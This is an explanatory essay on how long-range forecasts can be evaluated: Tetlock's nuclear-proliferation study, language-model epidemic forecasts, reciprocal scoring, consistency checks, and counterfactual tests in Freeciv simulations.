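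In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked some of his political experts to estimate the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to national borders over the same periods. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known warning signs, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues were able to score the answers in 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

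On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other professionals. They also beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the other professionals 0.092, so expertise made no detectable difference, and accuracy fell faster as forecasts extended further into the future. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that, given a random pair of countries, one that became a nuclear power within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and the other professionals 89%.

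These results count against the view that forecasting world politics decades ahead is impossible. The specialists had no scored record of 25-year forecasts, so a sceptic in 1988 would have had good grounds for ignoring them, but they were right to a useful degree. This is limited evidence, though, because the study had 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, the successes rest on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the questions may have been fairly easy. Tetlock and colleagues also considered how different events would have changed the results. If Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown, but if there had been a nuclear war, it would have vanished.

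Forecasters that do better at short range can even do worse at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 12 weeks of case counts from 1,339 American measles seasons between 1928 and 1962, without telling them what the numbers represented. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to make better forecasts two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The stronger models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it, so the top of their forecast range was far too high when the epidemic peaked and declined.

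The same reversal appeared in simulated epidemics, but not in series that grew in a straight line before they crashed. Telling models what the numbers represented helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, then gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no questions hid the problem, because a forecast slightly above a threshold and one millions of times above it can get the same score. A model chosen for its two-week record would have been a bad choice for a twenty-week forecast.

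### Short-term indicators

One way to get feedback before a distant outcome is to predict something measurable that should change sooner. Suppose the housing policy has a 50% chance of success, and permits for new homes would rise by 2028 in 80% of the cases where it succeeds and 40% of those where it fails. If permits rise, the chance of success goes up to 67%. If they don't, it falls to 25%. The forecaster gets some feedback after two years instead of nineteen.

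But the 80% and 40% are unverified claims too, unless someone has followed enough similar policies to the end. Good forecasts of an indicator don't guarantee good forecasts of the thing it is supposed to indicate. In Epoch AI's survey, the same respondents who predicted several benchmarks closely were wrong by half about revenue.

Another option is to forecast what informed people will think later, such as the probability they will give in five years to a nuclear war by 2100. That question resolves in five years, and the answer will be informative if opinion follows the evidence. The risk is that opinion follows fashion instead, and forecasters learn to predict that.

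### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal scoring* rates forecasts without using the outcome. Organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close she comes to the other group's median forecast. If she expects the others to work hard and report honestly, her best strategy is to forecast the outcome as accurately as she can.

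In the first of two studies, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked, so that they could compare it with ordinary scoring. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, a proper score based on outcomes, or a control group accountable to neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. In the second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, which produced a ranking of the policies while the pandemic was still going on. The researchers say the ranking holds up in hindsight, but nobody can observe the policies' true effects, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

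The method rewards agreement, and people can agree without being right. If three people must predict how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three answers match, they could win by all modelling carefully and saying 500 million, by all doing a quick search and saying 100 million, or by all saying zero. Karger and colleagues show that participants will settle on the careful answer if they all know that at least one of them always does the work and all expect careful work to lead to the same number. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts worked for months and did not arrive at the same numbers.

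A forecaster who knows better than her peers also has a reason to hide it. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 privately gave the olympiad result a 20% chance but correctly guessed that the other group would say 2.3%. Her best answer would have been 2.3%. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Such teams help with missing facts, but not with an assumption the whole group shares.

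### Consistency checks

Some forecasts contradict each other, which anyone can check before the outcome is known. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and so must all the candidates' chances of winning an election. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

For distant risks, a useful check is to combine the yearly chances correctly. If a nuclear war has an independent 1% chance each year, the coverage formula gives a 63% chance of at least one in a century. Tetlock and colleagues note that some people say 100%, because they add the yearly chances together, while others stay at 1%. A forecaster who gives a war a 10% chance in five years and 12% in 25 should be able to explain why she expects the risk to fall, since a constant risk would give 41% over 25 years. Her two forecasts could be consistent if she thinks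 the danger might soon pass.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used such checks to improve an AI forecaster. For each question, the system generated related questions and forecast them all. A second model then reconciled the forecasts, using the written reasoning behind them. This removed over 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

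Consistency alone did not bring accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues had an untrained model reconcile the forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent but about 4% less accurate than the originals. Someone who gives every candidate in a race an equal chance is also consistent, even if some candidates are far more likely to win. The successful version had learned from questions with known outcomes, so it relied on feedback as well as logic. For questions that will never resolve, consistency checks can therefore reveal errors, but they provide very little evidence that a forecast is accurate.

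### Worlds that can be run again

Causal forecasts can be scored against actual outcomes if they are about the world of a computer game. In Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, computer-controlled nations build cities, trade and fight. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, save a game, copy it, change one thing in one copy and let both continue. In their pilots, they switched a nation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, then asked AI models what would happen. Researchers can see what happens both with and without the change, which is impossible in the real world. The game can also supply hundreds of wars and collapses, which are too rare in the real world to practise on.

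*CivWorldBench*, a larger project, tests whether good ordinary forecasters are also good at predicting the effects of a change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built 475 such worlds. From a saved game they run an unchanged copy, a copy with a real change, and a copy with a *placebo*, a change that should make no meaningful difference. They then compare the predicted effects with the actual ones:

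score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects).

If a change adds 10 cities, a forecast of 10 scores 1, a forecast of no effect scores 0, and a forecast of 25 scores −0.5.

Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting all eleven scored below zero, which is worse than predicting no change. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. Many models revised their forecasts about as much after a placebo as after a real change. Apparently they treated any change they were told about as important.

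Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably indicate skill at related tasks. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting how quantities such as treasuries and city counts would develop, but it did slightly worse than chance at inferring the nations' hidden personalities. Of the four models that advised a player, Kimi K3 was the best ordinary forecaster, but its advice had the worst estimated effect on the player's score. Four advisers are too few to establish a rule. The models' overall benchmark scores, which include all these skills, correlated with their results on real forecasting leaderboards, although each comparison covered at most six models.

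Experience with similar worlds seems to help. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for predicting effects rose from −0.60 to +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual covering the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Even complete knowledge of the game would give a score of only about +0.39, because reloading a saved game can change its random events, so some of the difference between two copies is luck. Lee and colleagues suggest running each version many times, so that a 70% forecast could be compared with how often the outcome actually occurs in that one situation.

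The weakness is that Freeciv is very different from anything a government does. Its nations follow fixed programs and don't adapt as people would. Li and colleagues had to alter the game because several personality traits had little or no effect on how nations behaved. A model that succeeds in Freeciv might have learned only that game, though one that fails probably shouldn't get much trust on housing policy, since the real problem is harder.

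### Deciding before the answer comes

There is a case for giving these forecasts little weight even when capable people make them. The XPT recruited talented people, paid attention to their incentives and gave them months, yet individually they did not beat a forecast of "nothing will change" over about three years. On the long-run questions, the two groups remained far apart, and their short-term scores did not show which group to believe. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that such numbers "read more like opinion polls". A number can also do harm if it makes an opinion look like a measurement. A minister who hears "3%" may not realise that equally qualified people would have said 0.3% or 15%, and might have done better to look for a plan that works tolerably in all three cases.

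A minister who has to decide this year must act on some view of the chances. Suppose a flood barrier costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. Building it makes financial sense if the chance of the flood is above 2%. If her advisers say 4% and 10%, she should build it despite their disagreement. If they say 0.5% and 4%, the decision depends on who is right, so she can spend money on finding out. Advisers who said only that a flood was "a real possibility" would be no more accurate, and she couldn't tell whether to build the barrier or whether any disagreement between them mattered.

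The no-change rule's success is also less damaging than it looks. The rule did well partly because many of the XPT's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A government that followed it would never prepare for anything new. Karger and colleagues argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead would be very valuable if they helped prevent a catastrophe.

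People should state probabilities even for events that won't be checked soon, but the sceptics are right about how little to trust them. Tetlock's nuclear specialists earned some trust on slow-moving subjects with known warning signs. No comparable evidence supports choosing between a 1% and a 5% chance of extinction, so a plan that makes sense at only one of those figures rests on little more than opinion. Written probabilities can at least be scored later. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.
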